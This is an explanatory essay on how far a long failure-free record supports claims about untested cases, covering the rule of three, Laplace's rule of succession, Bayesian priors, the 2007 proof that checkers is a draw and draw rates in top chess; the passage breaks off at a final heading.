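# What a long safe record can and cannot show about untested cases

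## What a clean record shows and what a proof shows

A *clean record* is a finite run of observed uses or tests in which no failure occurred. It usually gives good evidence that a system will work the next time, but much weaker evidence that it will work every time from now on. It gives almost no evidence that the system will work in a new kind of situation, unless someone adds an assumption that connects the new cases to the old ones. A proof establishes that failure cannot occur in any case it covers, including cases nobody has tried.

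### Rates and universal claims

A claim about a rate sets a limit on how often something happens, for example "this pump fails to start less than once in a thousand attempts". A *universal claim* is about every possible case, for example "this pump never fails to start". One failure in ten thousand attempts refutes the universal claim but is compatible with the claim about the rate.

A run of successes does not prove a general claim the way a single failure disproves it. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (8 = 5 + 3, for instance). *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) uses it as an example of a very long clean record. Mathematicians have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, about two billion billion cases, without an exception. The conjecture was still unproved when the paper was written,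 and checking alone could never prove it, because an exception might always lie beyond the last number checked.

David Hume described the general difficulty, now called the problem of induction, in 1739. People who have always found bread nourishing expect the next similar loaf to nourish them too. Hume argued that this expectation depends on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and we can imagine a loaf that looks the same but is poisonous. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume did not suggest that people should stop making such inferences, which he attributed to habit. Some philosophers reply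 that we need to prove only that the next loaf will very probably nourish us. The statistical treatment of clean records takes roughly this approach, and it too needs assumptions that the record does not supply.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. A single trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, a statistician looks for the value of p at which a clean run of n trials would have only a 5% chance:

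(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of such test runs would have turned up a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with it. They give the rule for samples of more than 30.

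After 1,000 clean trials the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If people then use the system a million times, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures. Lower rates are easier to miss. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, and it would go on to fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Dividing the limit by ten takes ten times as many clean trials.

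The figure of 3/n is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug makers to use the rule for a side effect that did not appear in the trials. If the trials were small, the rule can therefore assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The same paper notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as age groups. If a trial of 1,000 patients included 60 people over eighty and none of them came to harm, the limit for people over eighty is 3/60, or 5%. If the trial included nobody over eighty, the rule gives no limit for them at all.

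The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for researchers who pool medical studies, lists two questions to ask about any report of zero events: how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A trial with a thousand patients may have a clean record only because its questionnaire was poor.

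The bound 3/n stays above zero however large n becomes. The rule of three can therefore support very strong claims about rates, but it cannot show that an event never happens.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace approached the same kind of evidence through probabilities of belief. His method starts from a *prior*, the probability that a person assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the data, and then updates it. Laplace treated every possible success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset, which statisticians call a uniform prior. On that assumption, if a system has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds on the next trial is

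(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 1,000 clean trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next trial will be clean at 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. Laplace counted 5,000 years of recorded history as 1,826,213 sunrises and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers mocked him for this, somewhat unfairly. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands the principle that governs days and seasons. The formula captures only the support that comes from repetition.

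The extension to more than one future trial is more sobering. Under a uniform prior, the probability of n successes in a row is the average of θ^n over all success rates θ between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m successes in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the probability that the next m trials are all clean, given that the first n were:

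(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n clean trials, the chance of m more without a failure is about one half when m equals n, and exactly one half when m is n + 1. By this calculation, a system with 1,000 clean trials has an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure. Its chance of completing the next million is about one in a thousand, and the chance approaches zero as m grows. The English logician Augustus De Morgan, who did much to popularise Laplace's work, pointed out that if someone has examined 100 instances and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being like the first 100. Zabell calculates that 5,000 years of daily sunrises give a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

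De Morgan thought the result was correct, and that it seems wrong because people bring other knowledge to such questions. He regarded the rule's probabilities as minimums that this other knowledge may raise. This is an important concession for a safety argument, because the argument then depends less on the record and more on whatever else is known about the system.

### The role of the prior

The uniform prior also assigns probability zero to "this system never fails". It spreads belief evenly over infinitely many possible success rates, so the single value of exactly 100% receives no share. Updating multiplies the starting odds by a number, so zero stays zero whatever the record. Zabell argues that a prior of zero is therefore not neutral, because it amounts to certainty that the universal claim is false.

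Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys found a solution in 1919, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane developed it in 1932. They gave the universal claim a positive prior probability and spread the rest over the other possible success rates. The record can then favour one hypothesis over another by a factor called the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the record under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A run of 1,000 clean trials has probability 1 if the system never fails, and 1/1,001 if its success rate has a uniform prior. The likelihood ratio in favour of "never fails" is therefore 1,001, or n + 1 for n clean trials.

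The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who gave "never fails" a probability of 1 in 1,000 started with odds of 1 to 999. After 1,000 clean trials, with a uniform spread of failure rates as the alternative, the odds are 1,001 to 999, and the probability is about one half. The table repeats this calculation for other prior probabilities.

| Prior probability of "never fails" | Probability after 1,000 clean trials | Probability that the next million trials are all clean |
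|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Two people who accept the same record and the same mathematics can thus disagree by a factor of nearly a thousand about the next million uses. More data of the same kind would eventually bring their estimates together, unless one of them started at zero.

The likelihood ratio of 1,001 is rather generous, because the alternative includes systems that fail half the time or nearly always. A thousand clean trials easily rule out such systems, but few engineers would have taken them seriously anyway. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for more realistic alternatives. The likelihood ratio becomes n/α + 1, where α = 1 is the uniform case and larger values of α concentrate the alternative on higher success rates. With α = 1,000, the alternative is a system expected to fail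 about once in a thousand uses. The same 1,000 clean trials then give a likelihood ratio of 2, so they hardly distinguish a system that never fails from one that rarely does. A prior of 1 in 1,000 rises only to about 1 in 500.

None of this determines what the prior should be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which covers events that are possible but have not yet occurred in the data, warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results and recommends using whatever information is available. Some software reliability researchers do this explicitly. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method in which an assessor first states a degree of confidence that the probability of failure is zero, or below some small bound. A calculation then combines this confidence with n clean runs to give the chance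 of passing t further demands, which rises with the strength of the prior and the ratio of n to t. The prior has to come from evidence other than the clean record, such as how the engineers built and checked the software or experience with similar systems, because otherwise the assessor counts the same evidence twice.

### Four assumptions that carry a record forward

All of these formulas treat past and future cases as draws from one urn. Zabell traces this image, and the doubts about it, back to the early history of probability. The philosopher C. D. Broad, writing in 1918 about the inference that all ravens are black, recognized that an observer sees only nearby ravens. Later theorists replaced the urn with a more exact condition called exchangeability, under which the probability of any set of results does not depend on their order. For a system in use, this comes down to four practical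 assumptions: future cases arrive in the same mix as past ones, the system stays the same, the trials are independent, and the system does not behave differently because it is being watched.

Reliability engineers call the mix of situations that a system meets in use, with their frequencies, its *operational profile*. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a document for a European Space Agency project, define statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces the test cases with the same probabilities they would have in actual use. If the mix changes, the bound no longer holds. Suppose 1,000 clean trials included no case of some rare type, this type makes up 1% of later use, and the system fails on it every time. The failure rate in service is then 1%, more than three times the limit from the rule of three. In many settings nobody knows the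 profile well enough to rule this out. Bishop (2017), in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, names the protection systems of nuclear plants as a constrained setting where the profile can be known well enough, because a safety analysis of the plant estimates how often each kind of incident will place a demand on the system. Even there, he thinks it unlikely that the test profile exactly matches the real one.

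The sample of cases checked for Goldbach's conjecture is lopsided, though nobody was careless. Every even number that mathematicians have checked one by one is smaller than every even number they have not. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest that even if the conjecture turned out to be false, the confirming cases would still make it highly likely that 10 to the power 10^100 obeys it. This reasoning treats a number with more digits than anyone could write down as if it were drawn from the same pool as the small numbers already checked. There are good reasons to expect large even numbers to obey the conjecture, since the number of ways to split an even number into two primes tends to grow with its size. But those reasons come from number theory, not from the tally of confirmed cases.

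A safe record is also evidence only about the version of the system that produced it, because software can behave very differently after a small edit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods that apply evidence from before a change to the new version by adding premises, such as an assumption that the change was an improvement, or prior confidence that the software is free of faults. An assessor who has no grounds for such a premise has to start a new record after the change.

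Trials are not independent when they are near-copies of one another. If a test team runs 100 different cases ten times each, and a program gives the same result every time it meets the same case, the team has 1,000 clean runs but only 100 pieces of evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. Similarly, when the same customers use a product in the same way every day, the number of uses can reach the millions while the number of distinct situations barely grows.

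The assumption that a system behaves the same when unwatched is the hardest one to check from the record alone. A kitchen that is spotless whenever an inspector visits may always be clean, or it may be clean only during inspections. Both hypotheses give a run of clean inspections a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand more clean inspections would not change the odds. The same is true of "never fails" and "never fails on the kinds of case tried so far". Telling such hypotheses apart requires a different type of evidence, such as an unannounced visit, a case of an untried kind, or knowledge of how the system works inside.

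### Proof, and the record that amounts to one

A proof can establish a claim about every case without testing any of them. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, but checking a trillion values would bring us no nearer to certainty about the rest. We can prove it by writing n² + n as n × (n + 1). One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, and an even number times any whole number is even, so the result is even for every n. Engineers can sometimes prove a program safe in the same way, once they have defined "safe" as an exact logical statement. The proof applies to the program as they have described it. Whether the physical machine matches that description is a question of fact, so Hume's problem of induction still applies.

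A clean record is itself a proof in one situation, when it covers every possible case. Suppose the number of possible cases is finite, say N, and each check covers a new one. With a prior that treats every possible number of good cases as equally likely, the probability that all N are good after n clean checks is (n + 1)/(N + 1), a result Broad published in 1918. For N = 1,000, this probability is about one half after 500 checks, 99.9% after 999, and 1 after 1,000. The final value is the same for any prior that did not rule out the record from the start, because no case remains unchecked.

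Whether this is practical depends on N. A function that takes a single byte has 256 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. Even a complete check removes only some of the assumptions. The mix of cases and their independence no longer matter, since every case is in the record. But the list of cases must be complete, and the system must give the same result when a case comes up again, whether or not anyone is watching. Board games meet this last condition because the legal moves in a position are the same for every player on every occasion, which helped make it possible to prove that checkers is a draw.

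## Checkers: a long-suspected draw that was proved

Checkers, which the British call draughts, is a game for two players on an 8 × 8 board. Each side starts with twelve pieces on the dark squares. Pieces move and capture diagonally forwards, a player who can capture must do so, and a piece that reaches the far row becomes a king, which can also move backwards. A player with no pieces or no legal move loses, and a repeated position counts as a draw. The *game-theoretic value* of a game is its result when neither side makes a mistake. Grandmasters conjectured for decades that the value of checkers is a draw, but until 2007 their only evidence was the games that people had played and analysed.

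### The record of play

The most impressive part of the record belongs to Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who dominated the game from the 1950s until shortly before his death in 1995. In *Marion Tinsley* (1996), Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last forty-five years of Tinsley's life. The last two came in a 1992 title match against Schaeffer's program Chinook. That leaves five before the match, although Schaeffer's team later counted three from 1950 to 1991.

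Many of Tinsley's games were draws. According to the University of Alberta, he won a 1956 title match against Walter Hellman with three wins and 35 draws. He also beat Elbert Lowder with 15 wins, 10 draws and no losses. Results like these show that Tinsley was better than the people he played, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a perfect opponent could have beaten him.

Title matches give a broader sample. Since 1934, players in the main championship have chosen the first three moves by lot, because they consider the standard starting position boring, and they play each opening once from each side. Pask (2025), in *Presenting the games of the 33rd 3-Move World Championship Checkers Match*, reports that 927 of the 1,187 games in the 33 matches up to June 2025 were draws (78%). In the June 2025 match, the champion, Sergio Scarpetta, and the challenger, Melikaya Nonyukela, drew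 24 of the 30 games that counted (80%) and won three each. An official review annulled two other games.

Pask checked the games with KingsRow, a strong checkers program, and found that in four of the 24 draws one player had missed a win. In the fifth game Nonyukela made a move that almost certainly loses and later made a second losing move, but Scarpetta missed the win both times. A game can therefore end in a draw because both players made mistakes.

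Some wins are also too deep for players to find. In a game in 1990, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley told him he would regret it. Chinook was searching about twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better. It lost, and Schaeffer later worked out that the program would have had to look sixty moves ahead to see that the tenth move was the mistake. If Black had a forced win this deep from the starting position, players would miss it and title matches would still mostly end in draws. Mostly drawn title matches are therefore about as likely if checkers is a win that nobody can find as they are if it is a draw.

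Careful analysis away from the board was not much more reliable. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes the "100-year position", which a checkers journal published in 1800 with the claim that White wins. Players argued about it for a century until a paper in 1900 persuaded them that the claim was right. In 1997 the grandmaster Don Lafferty asked Schaeffer to confirm it, and Chinook found almost at once that the position is a draw. The accepted analysis was wrong at the third move.

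### How one win became a "solved" game

Long before 2007, many people thought that computers had already solved checkers. The belief goes back to a single game in 1962 (1963 in some accounts), when Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. Samuel, an IBM researcher and a pioneer of machine learning, had arranged the game because he needed a good example of the program's play for a book.

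The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces the game with comments from Schaeffer's book on Chinook. IBM described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he first won the state title four years after the game. The position was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave away a king for nothing. The program later blundered too, allowing a draw that Nealey overlooked. In a rematch the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight.

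The impression persisted despite the losses. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years, and in 1979 the magazine *Omni* claimed that computers had been unbeatable at it for several years. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why Canada's main science funder had rejected his proposal for checkers research, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

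*Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) distinguishes three senses in which checkers might be called solved. Samuel had solved it "publicly", because the press believed he had. Chinook had solved it "practically", because it had become almost unbeatable, losing only one of its last 242 games against the strongest players in the world. Even if it had lost none, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on its loss rate at 3/242, or about 1.2%, and only against opponents of that kind. Nobody had yet solved the game provably.

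### Three levels of solution

Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist, set out the usual definitions in 1994.

| Level | What someone must know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The game-theoretic value of the starting position | Hex: the first player wins, but on large boards nobody knows how |
| Weak | The value, and a strategy that secures it from the start | Go-Moku (five in a row): the first player wins, and a program can show it |
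| Strong | The value of every position that can arise | Awari, an African board game |

Allis added the condition that the weak and strong levels must be achievable with reasonable computing resources. Without this condition, almost every board game would count as solved, because a computer with unlimited time could try every line of play.

Schaeffer's team announced a weak solution of checkers in the journal *Science* in July 2007, after eighteen years of work. From the starting position, either player can secure at least a draw against any opponent, and the team has a program that does so. Unlike the record of title matches, the result covers opponents and moves that no player has faced. One part of the proof works backwards from the end of the game, and the other works forwards from the beginning.

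### Working backwards from the end

In *retrograde analysis*, a computer starts with finished games and works backward. It first marks as lost every position in which the player to move has no pieces or no legal move. It then marks a position as a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move gives the opponent a winning position. The computer repeats these two steps until it can mark nothing new. The remaining positions are draws because neither side can force a win.

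Captured pieces never return, so the team could solve positions with fewer pieces first. There are 120 positions with one piece. In 64 of them the piece is a king, of either colour, on one of 32 squares. In the other 56 it is an ordinary piece, of either colour, on one of 28 squares, because it becomes a king on the other four. The side with the piece wins all of them. Every line of play from a two-piece position leads to a one-piece position with a known value or to a repetition, and the same reasoning applies to positions with three or more pieces.

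The number of positions grows quickly with the number of pieces, from about 7,000 with two pieces to 149 million with five and 35 trillion with ten. The team needed seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute the positions with up to eight pieces. They then stopped because the full proof was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, the same computation took a month. They finished the ten-piece positions in 2005, and the complete database holds the value of 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. Chess players use similar tables, called endgame tablebases.

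The database contains fewer than one in ten million of all checkers positions, but it saves a great deal of searching. One ten-piece position takes 279 *ply* (moves by one player) to win by force, and a program that reaches it during a search can look up the result instead of following the game to its end. Captures are compulsory, so the board clears quickly and lines of play soon reach ten pieces.

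### One good reply against every move

The other part of the proof has to connect the starting position, with its 24 pieces, to the database. It can leave out most of the positions in between, because a player seeking a draw needs only one adequate move at each turn. But the proof must cover every move the opponent could make.

A game that lasts four moves, with three options at every turn, can go 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways. Black moves first and third, and White moves second and fourth. To prove that Black can avoid losing, we choose one move for Black at each turn and check all of White's replies, which gives 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 games. If all nine end in a draw or a win for Black, the proof is complete. Proving that White can avoid losing also takes 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 9 games. The game in which both players follow their chosen moves belongs to both sets, so 17 of the 81 games are enough to prove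 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The saving grows with the length of the game. With forty moves and three options at each, there are about 12 billion billion possible games, and a proof needs to check about 7 billion of them. In general, a proof needs to check roughly the square root of the total, as long as the prover picks a good move for the defending side every time. After a poor choice, the prover has to start again with another move.

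This explains most of the gap between the size of checkers and the size of the computation. The figure of 5 × 10^20 positions counts every arrangement of pieces on the board, including many that no game could reach, such as twelve kings against twelve kings. Schaeffer and Lake estimated in 1996 that fewer than 10^18 could arise under the rules with reasonable play. The square root of that is 10^9, so in the best case a proof might need only a billion positions, though they pointed out that the hard part is knowing which billion. The forward search examined about 10^14 positions, far more than the best case but only about one in five million of the full count.

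### The forward search

*Solving Checkers*, a 2005 paper by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, describes the method. By then they had solved their first tournament opening, the White Doctor. A program called the manager keeps the tree of moves and replies and selects the positions that need work next. It sends them to other computers, about fifty in the project's last year, which run programs called solvers. A solver may prove that a position is a win, a loss or a draw, or it may prove only a limit, such as "at least a draw". If it can prove nothing, it returns an estimate of who is ahead.

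The manager chooses positions by *proof-number search*, a technique that Allis and his colleagues developed for yes-or-no questions such as "can Black get at least a draw here?" Every undecided position has a proof number, the smallest number of further positions that must be settled before the answer could be yes. When Black is to move, this is the lowest proof number among Black's options, because one good move is enough. When White is to move, it is the sum over all White's options, because Black must have an answer to each. A second number gives the corresponding minimum for the answer no.

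Suppose Black can choose between move A, to which White has five replies, and move B, after which White must make a capture. Their proof numbers are 5 and 1, so the search looks at B first. If the position after the capture turns out to need eight further results, B's number rises to 8 and the search switches to A. The search always follows the line that currently looks easiest to settle.

The manager also uses the estimates to postpone work. In the White Doctor proof, an ordinary piece was worth 100 points, and the manager at first treated any position with an estimated advantage above 125 as if it were decided. Once the tree was complete on that basis, it raised the threshold by five points and filled in the positions that no longer qualified. It repeated this until only proved results remained. The estimates affected the order of the work, but the finished proof does not depend on them.

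The first complete tree for the White Doctor opening took one month. Replacing its high-confidence estimates with proofs took more than a year. Any expert would have called the estimated positions hopeless for one side, but the losing side could delay the end by giving away pieces, and the solvers had to follow every such line.

### From 09-13 to a draw

Checkers players number the dark squares from 1 to 32 and describe a move by its first and last squares. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves, one of which is 09-13. If White replies 22-17, Black's only legal move is the capture 13-22, and the solvers proved that the resulting position is a draw. The position after 22-17 is therefore also a draw, so White can stop Black from winning after 09-13.

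White might still have a better reply than 22-17, so the team had to examine the other six. For each, they needed to find only one Black move that secured at least a draw.

| White's reply to 09-13 | Black's answer in the proof | Proved result for Black |
|---|---|---|
| 22-17 | 13-22 (compulsory) | Draw |
| 21-17 | 05-09 | At least a draw |
| 22-18 | 10-15 | At least a draw |
| 23-18 | 05-09 | At least a draw |
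| 23-19 | 11-16 | At least a draw |
| 24-19 | 11-15 | At least a draw |
| 24-20 | 11-15 | At least a draw |

None of White's replies wins, so 09-13 leads to a draw, and Black can get at least a draw from the starting position. The team then had to show that Black's other six first moves do not win, which takes only one good reply by White to each. For five of the six, the team chose a reply that forces Black to capture, which leaves a single line to analyse. White also has a reply of this kind to the sixth, 12-16, but human experts and the team's early analysis both suggested that it was a bad one. The team instead used 24-19, which allows Black seven moves, and settled all seven.

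That makes 19 openings out of roughly 300 possible three-move sequences, with seven after 09-13, five after the next five first moves combined, and seven after 12-16. The solvers worked on about 15 million positions for these openings. The team then removed the positions that the proof turned out not to need, which left 3.3 million.

### Checking the proof

A computation this long has many chances to go wrong. Schaeffer told the *New York Times* that the result was "a computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof", since no person could check every step (Chang, 2007). Every few months a computer miscopied a bit of data, and the team had to redo everything computed after that point. They ran consistency checks throughout.

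A more instructive mistake came in August 2004, when Schaeffer and colleagues thought they had completed the White Doctor proof. They then found that the program had left out some positions in which one side was ahead by seven or more pieces. Nobody doubted who was winning these positions, but the proof had to include them, and the team didn't resolve the last of them until January 2005.

Repeated positions caused a subtler difficulty. Because a repetition is a draw, a position's value can depend on the moves that led to it, so a program that stores "draw" for a position reached by one route may be wrong to reuse that answer when the position is reached by another. The team devised new methods for the solvers, and the manager did not store any value that a repetition might have affected.

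Some checks came from outside the main computation. Ed Gilbert, who wrote KingsRow, computed his own databases, and by 2005 he had confirmed the team's nine-piece results and 30% of the ten-piece results. Gilbert told The Checker Maven that the ten-piece database he released for home users covers positions with up to five pieces a side, so it would not settle a position with six against four. The team also compared the White Doctor proof with a standard book by Richard Fortman, which gives values for 428 positions in that opening, and found no contradictions. That comparison would probably have exposed a widespread fault but could easily have missed a rare one, especially as some of the 428 positions did not occur in the proof.

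Schaeffer's team also argued that an undetected error would probably not change the result. If the computed value of a position 40 ply from the start were wrong, they wrote, the chance that the error would carry back to the start and change the value of checkers is vanishingly small. This is a claim about probability inside a proof, and it depends on assumptions about the game.

Suppose the proof lists a position as safe for Black when Black in fact loses from there. White would play every move that leads there, but Black has about twenty turns along the way at which to choose something else. The starting position becomes a loss only if Black has no other adequate move at any of them. If the chance of having no alternative is one half at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of having none at any of the twenty is about one in a million. If it is 90% at each turn, the chance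 is about 12%. Compulsory captures raise the chance, because they often leave Black only one legal move. Independence is also doubtful for programming mistakes. The omission of 2004 affected a whole class of positions at once, and an error in a small endgame table would have spread to the larger tables the team built from it.

The argument also supports the team's conclusion that checkers is a draw more strongly than their claim that the program can never lose. Even if the game is still a draw despite the error, Black's strategy in the proof loses to an opponent who happens to reach that position.

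Mathematicians disagree about how much this sort of risk matters. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Formally verifying "checkers is a draw"*, one contributor said that mathematicians accept some probability of error when removing it would take enormous labour. Another replied that good mathematicians assign no such probability, but expect mistakes and look for them in the proofs they rely on. A formal version that a computer could check step by step would remove most of the doubt about the reasoning, though checking programs can also contain errors.

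### What a weak solution leaves out

The proof covers only the positions that can arise when a player follows its strategy from the start. If a player has already departed from the strategy, the proof may not apply. It also does not always show how to win after an opponent blunders, because the team only had to show that the strategy never does worse than a draw. When the result appeared, the team had solved 21 of the 156 three-move openings that tournament players used, so most championship games began from positions outside the proof. A strong solution would need the value of all 5 × 10^20 positions, and the team estimated that it would fill about a billion gigabytes even with excellent compression.

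The solution also doesn't show how games will end when players don't follow it. Eighteen years after the proof, six of the 30 games that counted in the June 2025 title match still ended in a win. Schaeffer and Lake proposed a further level, an "ultra-strong" solution, which would choose among equally sound moves the one most likely to lead an opponent into a mistake. Finding that move requires knowing the opponent's weaknesses as well as the rules of the game.

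The 2007 proof assumes a particular set of rules, and people play more than 150 documented versions of checkers. The proof does not apply to the international game, which has a 10 × 10 board and lets ordinary pieces capture backwards and kings move many squares at a time. The same guarantee for that game would require a new proof.

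## Chess: almost every top game is drawn, and the game is unsolved

Chess uses the same 8 × 8 board as checkers, but each side starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the other side cannot parry. White moves first. Players can agree to a draw at any time, and a draw also results from threefold repetition or from stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack. Under the *fifty-move rule*, a player can also claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Nearly every expert believes that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, but unlike with checkers, no one has proved it.

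### An opinion older than the evidence

In the eighteenth century the leading player, François-André Danican Philidor, thought that the first move should be enough for White to win. In 1889 Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts agreed that with proper play "the legitimate issue of a game ought to be a draw". He cannot have based this on his own results. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the 20 games in his 1886 title match against Johannes Zukertort had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games had one.

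Draws became more common later, as players improved. The first three rows of the table come from W. F. Streeter's 1946 count of 5,598 tournament games.

| Games | Share drawn |
|---|---|
| International tournaments, 1851–1878 | 14% |
| International tournaments, 1881–1914 | 32% |
| International tournaments, 1919–1932 | 37% |
| World championship matches, 1886–1990 | 53% |
| Top correspondence events, 2010–2013 | 82% |
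| Top correspondence events, 2019 | 97% |

Correspondence players can think about a move for days, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use chess programs, the best of which are far stronger than any human player. In many correspondence tournaments, around 98% of games are drawn, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025).

Seventeen players began the federation's 33rd world championship final in November 2022. Each played all the others once, which made 136 games. The event ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, as Tani (2025) told the federation's congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All ten wins were forfeits that followed the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. According to *Aleksandr Dronov*, his page in an online database of games, he died on 7 December 2023 after drawing his other six games. The ten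 opponents who received these wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title.

The 32nd final, played from 2020 to 2022, was also mostly draws. Jon Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came when his opponent apparently entered the wrong move, according to The Spectator, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games included only one ordinary win. The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because the organisers could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. The next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws.

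All 126 finished games of the 33rd final were drawn, which is a clean record if we count a decisive game as a failure. By the rule of three, the share of decisive games between such players is then below 3/126, or about 2.4%. Adding the 57 or so finished games of the 34th final would lower the limit to about 1.6%, but it would be a mistake to add them yet, because any wins are more likely to be among the unfinished games. Players who see nothing left to play for can agree to a draw early, while a player with winning chances keeps going.

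The 2.4% limit applies to strong players with the engines of 2022 to 2025, starting from the normal position. It does not establish the game-theoretic value of chess, which is a win for White if White can force one, even if no player ever finds the winning moves.

### Engine matches and chosen openings

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game match, the superfinal, between its two best engines. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish, a free engine, drew 81 of the 100 games in Season 14 (2018–19), 47 in Season 27 and 43 in Season 28. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, it drew only 36. The engines became much stronger over these years, and because draws tend to become more common as skill increases, we would have expected the number of draws to rise.

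The organisers fix the first moves, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. The 50 openings for Season 28 averaged about eight moves. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) explains that they are heavily biased towards one side to avoid a large number of uninteresting draws. Most end with an engine estimate of about 1.00 for the favoured side, which the organisers regard as the borderline between a draw and a win.

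Stefan Pohl, who compiles collections of openings for engine tests, measured how much difference this makes. He took opening moves from games between strong human players and sorted them by an engine's estimate of White's advantage. He then had two engines, Stockfish 16 and Torch 1, play 1,000 fast games with each set. The table gives some of his results, from *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*.

| Estimated advantage for White after the opening | Share drawn |
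|---|---|
| Balanced openings (two sets) | 91.6% and 91.1% |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 56.9% |
| 0.95 to 1.04 | 45.6% |
| 1.05 to 1.14 | 35.6% |

The players, rules and thinking time were the same in every row, so changing the starting positions alone cut the draw rate from more than nine games in ten to about one in three. The limit of 2.4% decisive games would be too low by a factor of more than 25 for the openings in the last row. This is the problem of the operational profile again, with openings as the situations the players meet.

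Engine developers test with unbalanced openings because it is hard to tell which version is better when nearly every game is a draw. In 2021 Stockfish's developers adopted a set of these openings for testing changes to the program. Pohl (2021), in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected this to cut the draw rate from around 90% to around 50%. Correspondence players have started using unbalanced openings too. In Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), one participant in a new tournament that uses them looked forward to an event with almost no draws.

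These experiments are also some evidence about the value of chess. The engines often win when they start with a large enough advantage, so their draws from balanced positions do not simply reflect an inability to win. But the balance is itself an engine's estimate, and the engine would still rate the normal starting position as close to level if it contained a win too deep for the engine to detect.

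### Would these players have found a win?

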